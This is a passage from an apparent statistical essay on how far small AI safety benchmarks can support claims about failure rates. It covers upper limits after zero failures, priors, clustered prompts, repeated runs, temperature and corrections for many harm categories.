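After a single failure, the evaluator can no longer make the original claim, and the number of prompts needed rises by almost 60%. Evaluators should decide before they start how many failures to tolerate, because adding prompts after a failure to reach the total in the last column gives the model a second chance to pass. An evaluator might plan 59 prompts, see one failure and then add 34 more. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the model has a 4.8% chance of passing at the first attempt and a 2.6% chance of failing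 the first but passing the second. The chance of wrongly certifying it is then about 7.5%, not 5%.

Models that meet the target can also often fail a test that requires zero failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% meets a target of "below 1%", but it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 prompts without a failure. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is still only 74%. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same calculation to systems trained by trial and error, and shows that the number of tests needed grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the target. It uses 90% confidence, which lowers the number of clean trials needed to claim a failure rate below 5% from 59 to about 45.

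### What a single failure proves

GPT-4's one unsafe response proves that the model can respond unsafely in that configuration, provided that the annotators labelled the response correctly. How often this happens remains uncertain, since the Wilson interval runs from 0.2% to 5.4%. Claude 2.1's zero failures put an upper bound on its plausible failure rate for prompts of this kind, but can't prove that it never fails on them.

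Vidgen and colleagues write that their own benchmark has "negative predictive power", meaning that a score of 0% unsafe shows that the test found no safety risks but doesn't guarantee that there are none. (The term is easily confused with the negative predictive value of a medical test, which measures how far to trust a negative result.) Their caution is right, but zero failures on 100 independent prompts is still good evidence against a failure rate of 5% or 10%. That is useful because most of the models they tested had observed failure rates of 9% or more.

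How much a result of zero failures shows also depends on whether the grader would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm as well as how many patients it included.

People sometimes conclude that one failure always outweighs a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that this is wrong for questions about frequency. Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated failure rate and one half as high, and asks how much more probable a result is under one than under the other. The same calculation for 100 prompts gives:

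- If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result has probability 37% under the higher rate and 61% under the lower. It favours the lower rate by a factor of about 1.7. Exactly one failure favours the higher rate by a factor of only 1.2.
- If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result is likely either way (90% and 95%) and favours the lower rate by a factor of 1.05. One failure favours the higher rate by a factor of 1.9.

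So a result of zero failures is the stronger evidence only when the failure rate under the worse hypothesis is above a certain threshold. By Kaur's formula, that threshold is about 0.7% for 100 prompts.

Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Suppose the practical limit is 100,000 independent prompts. If the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even zero failures on all of them would cut the odds in favour of that rate by less than half. Larger benchmarks of the same kind can't realistically solve this. Kaur instead proposes a test that dangerous models usually fail and safe ones usually pass, because a few runs can provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary prompts. That seems right in principle, although Kaur's figures for such tests are illustrative and not measured.

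### From 100 prompts to a million requests

A failure rate that is hard to detect with 100 prompts can still produce many failures when the model is in use. The table assumes a million requests similar to the prompts in the set.

| True failure rate | Chance of 0 failures in 100 prompts | Expected failures in a million similar requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 37% | 10,000 |
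| 2.95% | 5% | 29,500 |

A result of 0/100 is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to almost 30,000 failures per million requests. These figures are not forecasts for a million real messages, because real traffic differs from the prompt set.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures at deployment scale from a small test with no observed failures. They note that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They first estimate each test query's failure probability, which can be above zero even if the one reply that an ordinary benchmark would record is a refusal. They then fit a line to the ten highest probabilities, on a transformed scale, and extend it to predict the failure probability of the riskiest query in a much larger set.

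For requests about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the predicted probability was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. That accuracy is impressive because the tests used at most 1,000 queries to make predictions about as many as 90,000, but the method assumes that both sets of queries come from the same distribution. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful sentence or keyword, which is easier to calculate than the probability that a grader would call a free reply harmful.

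### Can prior knowledge justify a lower limit?

Someone who already knows a model well may find an upper limit of 3% far too pessimistic. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, defend this kind of objection with a medical example. An established contrast agent, a substance used in medical imaging, causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's rate. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior that has the old agent's rate as its mean and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is below 0.75%. Updating this prior with the results from the 167 patients gives a 95% upper limit of 0.11%.

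With a Beta(1, b) prior, the 95% upper limit after no failures in n prompts is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + b)), or roughly 3/(n + b). The prior counts as b extra prompts without a failure. For 0/100, the uniform prior (b = 1) gives 2.9%, and the Beta(1, 99) prior from the previous section gives 1.5%. To claim a rate below 1% from the same result, a developer would need a prior equivalent to 199 prompts without a failure, which is hard to defend without earlier tests of about that size.

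Priors outside this family can have a much larger effect than their weight suggests. The contrast-agent example uses Beta(0.042, 27.96), which appears to add only 28 patients. If the first parameter were 1, the upper limit would be about 1.5% instead of 0.11%. Almost all of the reduction in the upper limit comes from the 0.042, which concentrates the prior near zero.

Supposedly neutral priors also give different upper limits. For 0/100, the Jeffreys prior gives an upper limit of 1.9%, about a third below the uniform prior's. Winkler and colleagues see such differences as a reason to think hard about the prior and use all available knowledge.

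Winkler and colleagues also warn against using upper limits as estimates. An upper limit is deliberately pessimistic, and the pessimism can build up in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also raises this problem. For example, a model with no failures in any of the five SimpleSafetyTests areas has an upper limit of 13.9% in each. Averaging the five limits gives 13.9% overall, although the limit for the combined result of 0/100 is 3.0%.

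### Formal bounds on harm rates

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives upper and lower bounds on the probability that a model replies harmfully to one fixed prompt, without relying on a prior. The upper bound is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit applied to repeated replies to that prompt, so reaching a given upper bound takes as many clean replies as the formulas above imply.

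The lower bound is new. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a reply, or in its opening, gives the probability of that reply or opening. The algorithm searches for openings that are already harmful and adds up their probabilities. The total can't exceed the true probability of harm, because including any harmful replies that the search missed could only increase the total.

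In one experiment, Nazeri and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, at temperature 1.0 and with a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful reply and gave an interval of 0% to 5.2% for the probability of one. The search showed that the probability was at least 4 in 10 million. This proves that the failure can happen, which sampling had not done, but the upper bound is still about 100,000 times the lower bound.

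The guarantee also rests on some strong assumptions:

- A "safety oracle" decides which texts are harmful, and the bounds are only as meaningful as its decisions. In this experiment it was a rule that looked for any of three chemical names.
- A reply that has become harmful stays harmful whatever follows. This is true of a keyword rule, but a human grader might excuse an early sentence after reading the rest.
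- The algorithm needs the model's next-token probabilities and internal activations, which outside evaluators of commercial models rarely have.

Most importantly for a benchmark, each bound covers only one prompt. Nazeri and colleagues leave bounds over distributions of prompts to future work, so their method doesn't yet bound a generalised rate.

For conventional software, mathematical proof can reduce the amount of testing needed. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone takes about three billion runs without a failure. If a proof covers 99% of the inputs, weighted by how often they occur, testing only has to cover the remaining 1%, and the number of runs falls by a factor of 100. Nazeri and colleagues explain that existing proof techniques don't readily carry over to language models, partly because the range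 of possible inputs and outputs is so large.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) targets a different quantity, the chance of encountering a type of failure the developer has not seen. This quantity suits a developer who fixes each problem and keeps testing, because known failures that the fixes would address no longer count. Like the rule of three, the method assumes independent test inputs.

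## When do many responses carry the information of only a few prompts?

The intervals and upper limits above assume that every response comes from an independent prompt. Evaluators often collect extra responses by running each prompt several times, rewording it or translating it. A model that fails on a prompt will probably fail on a close paraphrase too, so the extra responses provide less information than the same number of new prompts would.

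### Choice of prompts and randomness of responses

An observed failure rate could have come out differently for two reasons: the evaluator could have chosen other prompts, and the model could have given other responses to the same prompts. Miller separates the two. Let pᵢ again be the probability that the model fails on prompt i. Write V for the variance of pᵢ across the population of prompts, and W for the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is the variance of a single response. If the evaluator runs each of n prompts K times, the variance of the observed failure rate is

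(V + W/K)/n

More runs shrink W/K but don't change V, so the variance can't fall below V/n however large K is. Only new prompts can lower that limit.

In Miller's example, the pᵢ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so V = 1/12 and W = 1/6, and K runs multiply the single-run variance by (1 + 2/K)/3. Two runs remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. Running 100 prompts three times each takes 300 responses but is only as precise as running 180 prompts once.

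Failure probabilities on a safety benchmark are rarely spread so evenly across prompts, and their distribution affects how much repeated runs help. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three models that each have a 5% failure rate on a 100-prompt benchmark.

| How the model fails | 1 run per prompt | 10 runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time on every prompt | 2.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
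| Half the time on one prompt in 10 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Always on one prompt in 20 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The floor exists only for the generalised rate. For the benchmark rate, the prompts are fixed, so V drops out and enough runs will make the estimate as precise as needed. A developer who reruns the same 100 prompts after each update can therefore gain a lot of precision by repeating each prompt.

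### Why a lower temperature is no remedy

Setting the temperature to zero removes W but can increase V. Miller advises against it unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose the model answers each prompt with one of two words, and its failure probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0 it always gives the likelier word, so it always fails on half of the prompts and never on the rest. W falls to zero, but V triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run stays the same, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

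Temperature can also change the failure rate itself. If the failure probabilities at temperature 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 2/3, the average is 33%, but at temperature 0 the model fails on only 25% of prompts. With longer responses, the failure rate can instead be higher at temperature 0. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found that GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate was about 8% at temperature 0 and about 3% at 0.8, while the rates of three other models barely changed.

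### How often refusals change between runs

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much a model's responses to the same harmful prompt vary. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, for a total of 70,080 responses. Another language model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 runs.

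Larsen then drew a few runs at random for each prompt and checked whether their majority label matched the majority of all 20. A single run matched 92.4% of the time, three runs 95.0% and ten runs 97.8%. When the temperature was held fixed and the reference was the majority of five runs, one run matched 94.2% to 97.7% of the time and three runs 97.2% to 98.9%. The reference majorities include the runs they are checked against, which inflates these figures somewhat. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt.

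That advice is good for an evaluator who wants to know which prompts a model usually fails on, but it matters less for the overall failure rate. Labelling errors go in both directions, and the rate from a single run is correct on average, so a 7.6% chance of mislabelling a prompt doesn't put the failure rate off by 7.6 points. If new prompts are available, running 300 prompts once estimates the generalised rate at least as precisely as running 100 prompts three times.

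Larsen's results also show that temperature 0 doesn't make a model deterministic. Between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts still changed label across the five seeds. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical responses in 73.4% of cases and Qwen 2.5 7B in 17.6%. Larsen attributes the variation to tiny rounding differences in the hardware. The temperature of 0.01 in SimpleSafetyTests therefore reduces randomness but may not eliminate it.

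The instability was concentrated in borderline requests. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 labels agree. 89.3% of the 112 copyright prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts were unstable by this definition. Blunt requests like those in SimpleSafetyTests may get steadier responses than his average suggests. Some of the instability also comes from where the boundary between labels is drawn, and from graders who disagree about it. Counting partial compliance as refusal cut the share of prompts with changing labels from 24.9% to 11.4%.

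Broadwater tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, with five prompts from each of 18 risk categories. Each model answered every prompt three times at temperature 0, as in an ordinary benchmark, and then 100 times. On the three-run test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978, but over 100 runs GPT-OSS failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that a few runs per prompt can hide large differences in reliability.

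The number of runs probably can't explain this gap, because more runs make an average more precise but don't systematically raise or lower it. The three-run score gives half credit to a response that avoids harmful content without explicitly refusing, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. Even with half credit for such responses, the labels from the 100-run test would give Gemma a score of about 0.88 and GPT-OSS about 0.92. Gemma's shortfall of 0.10 is several times the random error expected from 270 responses to the same prompts, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

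Broadwater's data are better evidence of how much the definition of failure matters. If only harmful content counts as failure, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%, a ratio of about 4. Adding responses that don't explicitly refuse raises the ratio to 11, and adding gibberish, which only GPT-OSS produced, lowers it to 2.5.

### Paraphrases, templates and translations

A cluster is a group of responses that tend to fail together. Repeated runs of one prompt form a cluster, as do responses to paraphrases of one request, to translations of one prompt, or to prompts that fill in the same template ("How do I make ___ at home?").

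The loss of information depends on the cluster size m and on r, the correlation between the scores of two responses in the same cluster. If r is 1, all the responses in a cluster succeed or fail together. If r is 0, they are independent. Each score in a cluster shares some of its variance with the m − 1 others, which makes the variance of the overall rate larger than the independent formula gives by a factor known as the design effect:

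design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Suppose that an evaluator writes 20 base prompts, produces five paraphrases of each, and finds r = 0.6:

- design effect = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.6 = 3.4;
- effective sample size = 100/3.4, or about 29;
- standard error = √3.4, or about 1.84, times the one for 100 independent prompts.

With 10 failures in the 100 responses, the Wilson interval widens from 5.5%–17.4% to 3.4%–25.8%. With no failures, the one-sided upper limit rises from 3.0% to 9.7%.

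Writing more paraphrases hardly helps. Fifty per base prompt would produce 1,000 responses but raise the effective sample size only to 33, close to its ceiling of 20/0.6. Adding another 20 base prompts with five paraphrases each would double the original effective sample size to 59. Miller's formula for repeated runs is the same calculation with r = 1/3, the value that evenly spread failure probabilities give.

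The clustered standard error estimates the effect of clustering from the results themselves, without a separate figure for r. Let N be the number of responses, and let cluster c have m_c responses and x_c failures. For failure rates, the formula that Miller recommends amounts to

SE = √(Σ (x_c − m_c p̂)²)/N

where the sum runs over the clusters. It compares each cluster's failures with the number expected at the overall rate. Take 10 failures in 20 clusters of five. If they are all five paraphrases of two base prompts, the clustered standard error is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 3.0 from the ordinary formula. If they belong to ten different base prompts, it is only 2.2, because the failures are spread more evenly than independent ones usually would be.

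When there are no failures, the clustered standard error is zero, the same problem the Wald interval has. The results also can't be used to estimate r. An evaluator with no estimate of r from elsewhere can be cautious and count only the base prompts. With 20 base prompts, this gives an upper limit of 13.9%.

Miller measured how much clustering increases the standard error on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten languages each, the ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was only 1.10. All three are capability tests, and correlations between refusals on safety benchmarks could be higher or lower.

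Safety benchmarks can be clustered far more heavily. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded 200 harmful requests into 216,486 harmful and harmless prompts in 60 languages. Each request has three templates per language, and each template can be filled with up to five sets of harmful words. The variants do add information. Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to the 200 English originals but did so for 13.7% of the translated prompts. In a second collection built in the same way, testing only one version of each template missed roughly half of the templates that could produce a harmful answer. But the interval still has to account for the prompts being variants of only 200 requests.

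### Resampling whole clusters

The usual way to do so is a cluster bootstrap. It works like the ordinary bootstrap, except that it draws whole clusters instead of single responses and keeps every response in each cluster.

Neuwinger and colleagues resampled the 200 original requests, keeping each one together with all the variants derived from it. Gemma-4-31B gave harmful answers to 4.2% of the translated prompts, with an interval of 3.3% to 5.2%. If the roughly 170,000 harmful variants had been independent, the margin of error would have been about 0.1 percentage points instead of nearly a full point.

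Several other recent papers resample the right unit. *PersistBench* (2026) resamples prompts rather than individual responses when it calculates failure rates, because responses to the same prompt are not independent. *SameFact* (2026) averages the repeated runs for each matched pair of prompts and resamples whole pairs. It then repeats part of the analysis with the pairs clustered into 43 template families, in case pairs built from the same template also give similar results. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how models respond to scams, resamples 20 scenario families and warns that its intervals don't guarantee anything about performance in deployment.

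The choice of resampling unit can make a large difference to the width of an interval. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026), 500 simulated survey respondents shared between 57 and 120 distinct prompts. Resampling the prompts instead of the respondents made the median interval 2.27 times wider.

A cluster bootstrap is less reliable when there are few clusters. In simulations for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), its nominal 95% intervals covered the true value 91% of the time with 12 clusters and 92% with 15. Intervals based on the clustered standard error and the t distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal curve, covered it 93% to 95% of the time.

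Rare failures can also make intervals and tests unreliable. Neuwinger and colleagues report 0.0% for Olmo on the English originals, with an interval of 0.0% to 0.0%, although the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5%. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 84 responses for each of 20 items. A standard test of an effect on harmful compliance gave a p-value of 0.025 (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect), but a cluster bootstrap gave 0.18. The paper keeps the smaller value as its main result because the effect had the same sign in 99.5% of the resamples and a few resamples with almost no harmful responses had distorted the bootstrap test. That may be right, but with only 20 items the finding is tentative.

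### Planning the number of sources

An evaluator limited to 100 prompts has to decide how many separate sources they should come from. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of school maths problems from templates. The study repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems and recorded how much a small model's score varied between sets.

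| Templates × problems from each | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals | Coverage when resampling templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 | 51% | 85% |

The ordinary interval stayed about equally wide in all four designs, so with ten templates it missed the true score about half the time. Resampling templates helped, but ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

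Qiu recommends estimating r from other data before the evaluation. A pilot on 15 other questions gave r = 0.74. Multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by √(1 + (m − 1)r) brought their coverage to 93–98% in the designs with repeated templates. With r that high, going from five to ten problems per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

The correlation was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, where r was about 0.04. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 drawn at random. Qiu advises estimating r from earlier results on the same benchmark or, if there are none, from a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. A developer who retests a model after every update already has such results. However, Qiu tested only capabilities, and he warns that r can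 differ between models on the same benchmark. The correlation would also be harder to estimate for a safety-trained model with few failures.

Whether a group of prompts is a cluster in this sense depends on how the test set is chosen. Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, a maths benchmark, by subject and difficulty. When each test set contained whole groups chosen at random, ordinary intervals covered the true score only 58% of the time. When every set had the same mix of groups, they covered it 99% of the time. The five harm areas of SimpleSafetyTests resemble the fixed mix, so they don't reduce the effective sample size as long as another version of the benchmark would also have 20 prompts in each area.

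### Mean rate, any-failure rate and majority verdict

With several runs per prompt, "the failure rate" can refer to three quantities. The table shows their expected values for three models on 100 prompts with five runs each.

| How the model fails | Share of all responses that fail | Prompts with at least one failure | Prompts where most runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time on every prompt | 10% | 41% | 1% |
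| Half the time on 20 prompts | 10% | 19% | 10% |
| Always on 10 prompts | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The mean rate, in the second column, is the failure rate defined earlier. It describes what happens when someone asks once. The any-failure rate is more relevant to a user who keeps trying until the model complies. Among the prompts that ever produced compliance in Larsen's study, the median expected number of attempts to get it was two. The majority verdict shows which prompts a model usually fails on, but a prompt passes under it even if two of the five responses were harmful.

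The any-failure rate depends on the number of runs. For the model that fails 10% of the time on every prompt, it is 10% with one run, 41% with five and almost 100% with 100. Broadwater found that every model had fewer prompts with no failures in the 100-run test than in the three-run test, which would happen to any model that fails occasionally. An any-failure rate therefore can't be interpreted without K, the number of runs, and it is a mistake to compare it with another model's single-run rate.

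*Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, defines the mean rate and the any-failure rate separately for attacks. It also gives a way to estimate the any-failure rate for k runs from a larger set of recorded runs, by calculating the chance that k runs picked at random from the set include at least one failure. If a prompt fails in 2 of 10 runs, the estimate for three runs is 1 − (8 × 7 × 6)/(10 × 9 × 8), or 53%.

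Miller suggests printing the number of clusters next to the number of questions. A safety result with repeated runs should also give the runs per prompt and the temperature, and name the rate and the unit behind the interval. For the paraphrase example above, that would be:

- 20 base prompts, 5 paraphrases of each, 1 run per paraphrase at temperature 1.
- 10 of 100 responses unsafe (mean rate 10%; 95% Wilson interval 3.4% to 25.8%, for an effective sample size of 29 with r = 0.6).

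Evaluators should also keep the label of every response, because a cluster bootstrap can't be run on totals alone. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) had saved only the overall rates for some tests with 670 responses to 52 prompts, so it calculated Wilson intervals as if there were only 52 responses. For an observed rate of 10%, this interval is 4% to 21%, compared with 8% to 13% for 670 independent responses.

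## What can the counts in separate harm categories support?

Most safety benchmarks sort their prompts into harm categories, and most reports give a failure rate for each category. SimpleSafetyTests has 20 prompts per category, so one failure is a rate of 5%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 0.9% to 23.6%. With no failures, the interval is 0% to 16.1%. A category with one failure and a category with none could easily have the same true rate.

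Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators should analyse a benchmark's categories separately, because prompts from different categories don't come from a single distribution and a large benchmark can't make up for a small category. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a set of around 300 maths problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Separate analysis gives intervals that reflect the uncertainty in each category, but at these sizes most are too wide to be much use.

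### Two readings of small counts

Vidgen and colleagues write that several models show "a clear weakness on Child Abuse", and that it is the only harm area where Falcon (40B) responded unsafely without a system prompt. But Falcon failed only once, so its failures could not have appeared in more than one area. GPT-4's single failure fell in scams and fraud. If Falcon were equally likely to fail on all 100 prompts, there would be a 1 in 5 chance of its failure falling in child abuse. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would split the failures between two groups at least this unevenly. For 1/20 in child abuse against 0/20 in another area, it gives p = 1.

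Command looks more promising, with 4 failures in child abuse and 1, 2, 1 and 2 in the other areas. A chi-square test checks whether several groups could share one failure rate. If Command's ten failures were spread evenly, each area would have 2 failures and 18 other responses. The test squares each area's difference from those expected numbers, divides by the expected number and adds everything up:

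χ² = (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/2 + (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/18 = 3.33

With five areas, the chi-square test has four degrees of freedom and gives a p-value of about 0.50. The chi-square approximation is poor when expected counts are as low as 2, so we also did an exact calculation over every way to distribute ten failures among the 100 prompts, which gives p = 0.63. A model with ten failures and no weak area would have four or more failures in at least one area 52% of the time.

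This doesn't show that Command's rates are equal. With 20 prompts per area, the test can detect only large differences. If one area has no failures, another needs at least five before Fisher's test gives a p-value below 0.05, or seven if the first area has a single failure.

Some models do show large differences between categories, though. Wizard-Mega failed on 15 of 20 prompts in physical harm and 15 of 20 in scams and fraud, but only 5 of 20 in suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. A chi-square test for differences across the categories gives 17.6 (p ≈ 0.0015). So 20 prompts per category can support a claim that a model's failure rates differ between categories, if the differences are this large.

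### More models don't add prompts

Vidgen and colleagues also pool the results for all 15 models and both system-prompt settings. The pooled unsafe rates range from 18% for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders to 25% for scams and fraud. Child abuse is at 21%, one point above the rate for all areas together. Without the system prompt, the average calculated from the results table is 23% for child abuse, below physical harm (25%) and scams and fraud (31%). The data give little support to calling child abuse a "clear weakness" if that means models fail more often there than elsewhere. The phrase may be a judgement about severity, since any failure on child abuse is serious.

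Each pooled rate is based on 600 responses but is less precise than that number implies, because responses to the same prompt form a cluster and each area has only 20 prompts, however many models answer them. If the responses were independent, the gap between 18% and 25% would be about three standard errors, with p around 0.003. A correlation of just 0.05 within clusters would increase the standard error by more than half and push p above 0.05. A correlation that low would be surprising, since some harmful requests are more obvious than others.

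A category's failure rate also reflects how its prompts were written, as well as how the model handles the topic. Vidgen and colleagues found that models responded unsafely to 23% of commands and 18% of questions, but they draw no conclusion about phrasing because the set doesn't contain the same request in both forms. The same caution should apply to comparing harm areas, because the fraud prompts may be less blunt than the suicide prompts, or easier to answer without specialist knowledge.

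### The more categories, the more false alarms

A 95% interval misses the true rate 5% of the time. If a report gives 14 independent intervals, the chance that at least one misses is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%. With one interval for each of the five areas in SimpleSafetyTests, the chance is 23%.

Readers tend to look straight at the worst category, which makes things worse. Suppose that a model has a true failure rate of 5% in each of ten categories, with ten prompts per category. The chance of two or more failures in a given category is

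1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ = 8.6%

and the chance that this happens in at least one category is 1 − 0.914¹⁰, or about 59%. More often than not, then, a report on this model would show a category with a failure rate of 20% or more, and someone would write a paragraph about why the model struggles with that topic.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate, here 5%, by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests at or below 5%, however the tests are related. With five areas, each test has to reach p < 0.01, or equivalently each interval becomes a 99% interval. For Command's 4 failures in 20, the Wilson interval widens from 8.1%–41.6% to 6.2%–48.8%.

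False-discovery corrections instead control the expected share of false alarms among the results that the evaluator declares significant. In the usual one, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the evaluator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and declares the k smallest significant. This guarantees an expected share of at most 5% if the tests are independent or positively related.

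The SimpleSafetyTests results show how the two corrections can differ. Thirteen of the 15 models had at least one failure without the system prompt, so it makes sense to test whether the failure rate varies by area for those 13. Wizard-Mega has the smallest p-value, 0.0015, followed by StableLM at 0.0077. The rest are all above 0.2. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/13 = 0.0038, and only Wizard-Mega's p-value is below it. Benjamini-Hochberg compares the second-smallest p-value with 2 × 0.05/13, which is also 0.0077 to four decimals, so a slightly different test could put StableLM on either side of the threshold.

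The Bonferroni correction fits when even one false claim would be damaging, for instance if a company plans to announce that a competitor's model is weak on child abuse. The false-discovery correction fits screening, where the evaluator wants a list of categories to test further and a false lead only requires running some extra prompts.

Either correction requires deciding which tests to count. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how models' answers change with web search and other settings, applied Benjamini-Hochberg to its main tests. It labelled others as exploratory, including analyses of individual benchmarks, and reported their p-values uncorrected. This division is reasonable if the evaluator makes it before seeing the results and readers can see how many exploratory tests were run.

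### Fourteen categories of five questions

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 small models on 70 harmful questions, five in each of 14 categories. They used 12 attack methods, ranging from the plain question to elaborate disguises. For each question they averaged the success rate of the attacks over all models and methods. They then calculated a 95% interval for each category from its five question averages:

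mean ± 2.776 × s/√5

where s is the standard deviation of the five averages and 2.776 comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

The intervals have an average width of 0.265 on a scale from 0 to 1, ranging from 0.052 for malware to 0.464 for legal opinion. These widths are unreliable because a standard deviation from five values is a rough estimate. If the values follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one.

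Even so, the highest category, government decisions, clearly differs from the lowest, health consultation, with a mean of 0.609 (0.513 to 0.705) compared with 0.175 (0.086 to 0.264). Wang and colleagues conclude that the top and bottom groups differ reliably, but that the ordering in the middle doesn't mean much.

The difference between the two most extreme categories is statistically significant even if the pair was chosen after seeing the results. Such a choice requires a correction because fourteen categories can be paired in 91 ways, and the most different pair will look different even if all the true rates are the same. The paper describes a false-discovery correction for 65 other tests but not for the comparisons between categories. For this pair, the published intervals imply a p-value of about 0.00002, and multiplying by 91 for a Bonferroni correction gives 0.001.

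Selection does weaken the claim about the groups. Wang and colleagues put legal opinion in the low group, with a mean of 0.313, but its interval runs from 0.081 to 0.546 and overlaps the intervals of all six categories in the high group. The most extreme comparison available, with government decisions, gives a p-value of about 0.02, which isn't significant after correction for 91 pairs. Unlike legal opinion, health consultation is well separated from the top.

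The averaging affects the conclusion more than the selection does. Five questions can give intervals this narrow only because each question's score is averaged over hundreds of model-attack combinations, which removes nearly all the randomness of individual responses. A single model that answers five questions once each gives five pass-or-fail results, and if one is a failure, the Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 3.6% to 62.4%.

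The averages also describe small models in general, under this mixture of attacks. They don't show where any particular model is weak, and Wang and colleagues report that some model families have their own patterns. A reader learns little about whether one model is safe on health questions from the fact that 59 models did comparatively well on five of them.

Wang and colleagues checked their results against Sorry-Bench, a larger set of 440 questions, and found similar rates in most of its four broad domains. This is good evidence that the 70 questions aren't unusual overall. But the check can't confirm the gap between the two extreme categories, government decisions and health consultation, because both fall under the same Sorry-Bench domain, unqualified advice, and the comparison averages them together.

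### Partial pooling

An evaluator can estimate each category's failure rate separately (no pooling), treat all categories as sharing one rate (complete pooling), or take an approach between the two (partial pooling). Partial pooling moves each category's estimate from its own rate towards the overall rate, and moves it further when more of the variation between categories is likely to be chance. This movement is called shrinkage.

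StableLM failed on 3, 9, 0, 7 and 4 of the 20 prompts in each of the five SimpleSafetyTests areas, in the order of the table below.

1. The overall rate is 23/100 = 23%.
2. If every area had a true rate of 23%, chance alone would give the observed rates a variance of 0.23 × 0.77/20 = 0.0089.
3. The five observed rates (15%, 45%, 0%, 35% and 20%) have a variance of 0.0308.
4. Subtracting chance leaves 0.0219 as an estimate of the real variance between areas.
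5. The real share is 0.0219/0.0308, or 71%. Each area therefore keeps 71% of its distance from the overall rate.

For illegal items, the estimate is 23% + 0.71 × (45% − 23%), or about 39%. For Command, the observed variance is 0.0038, which is less than the 0.0045 expected from chance alone, so the estimate for each area is Command's overall rate.

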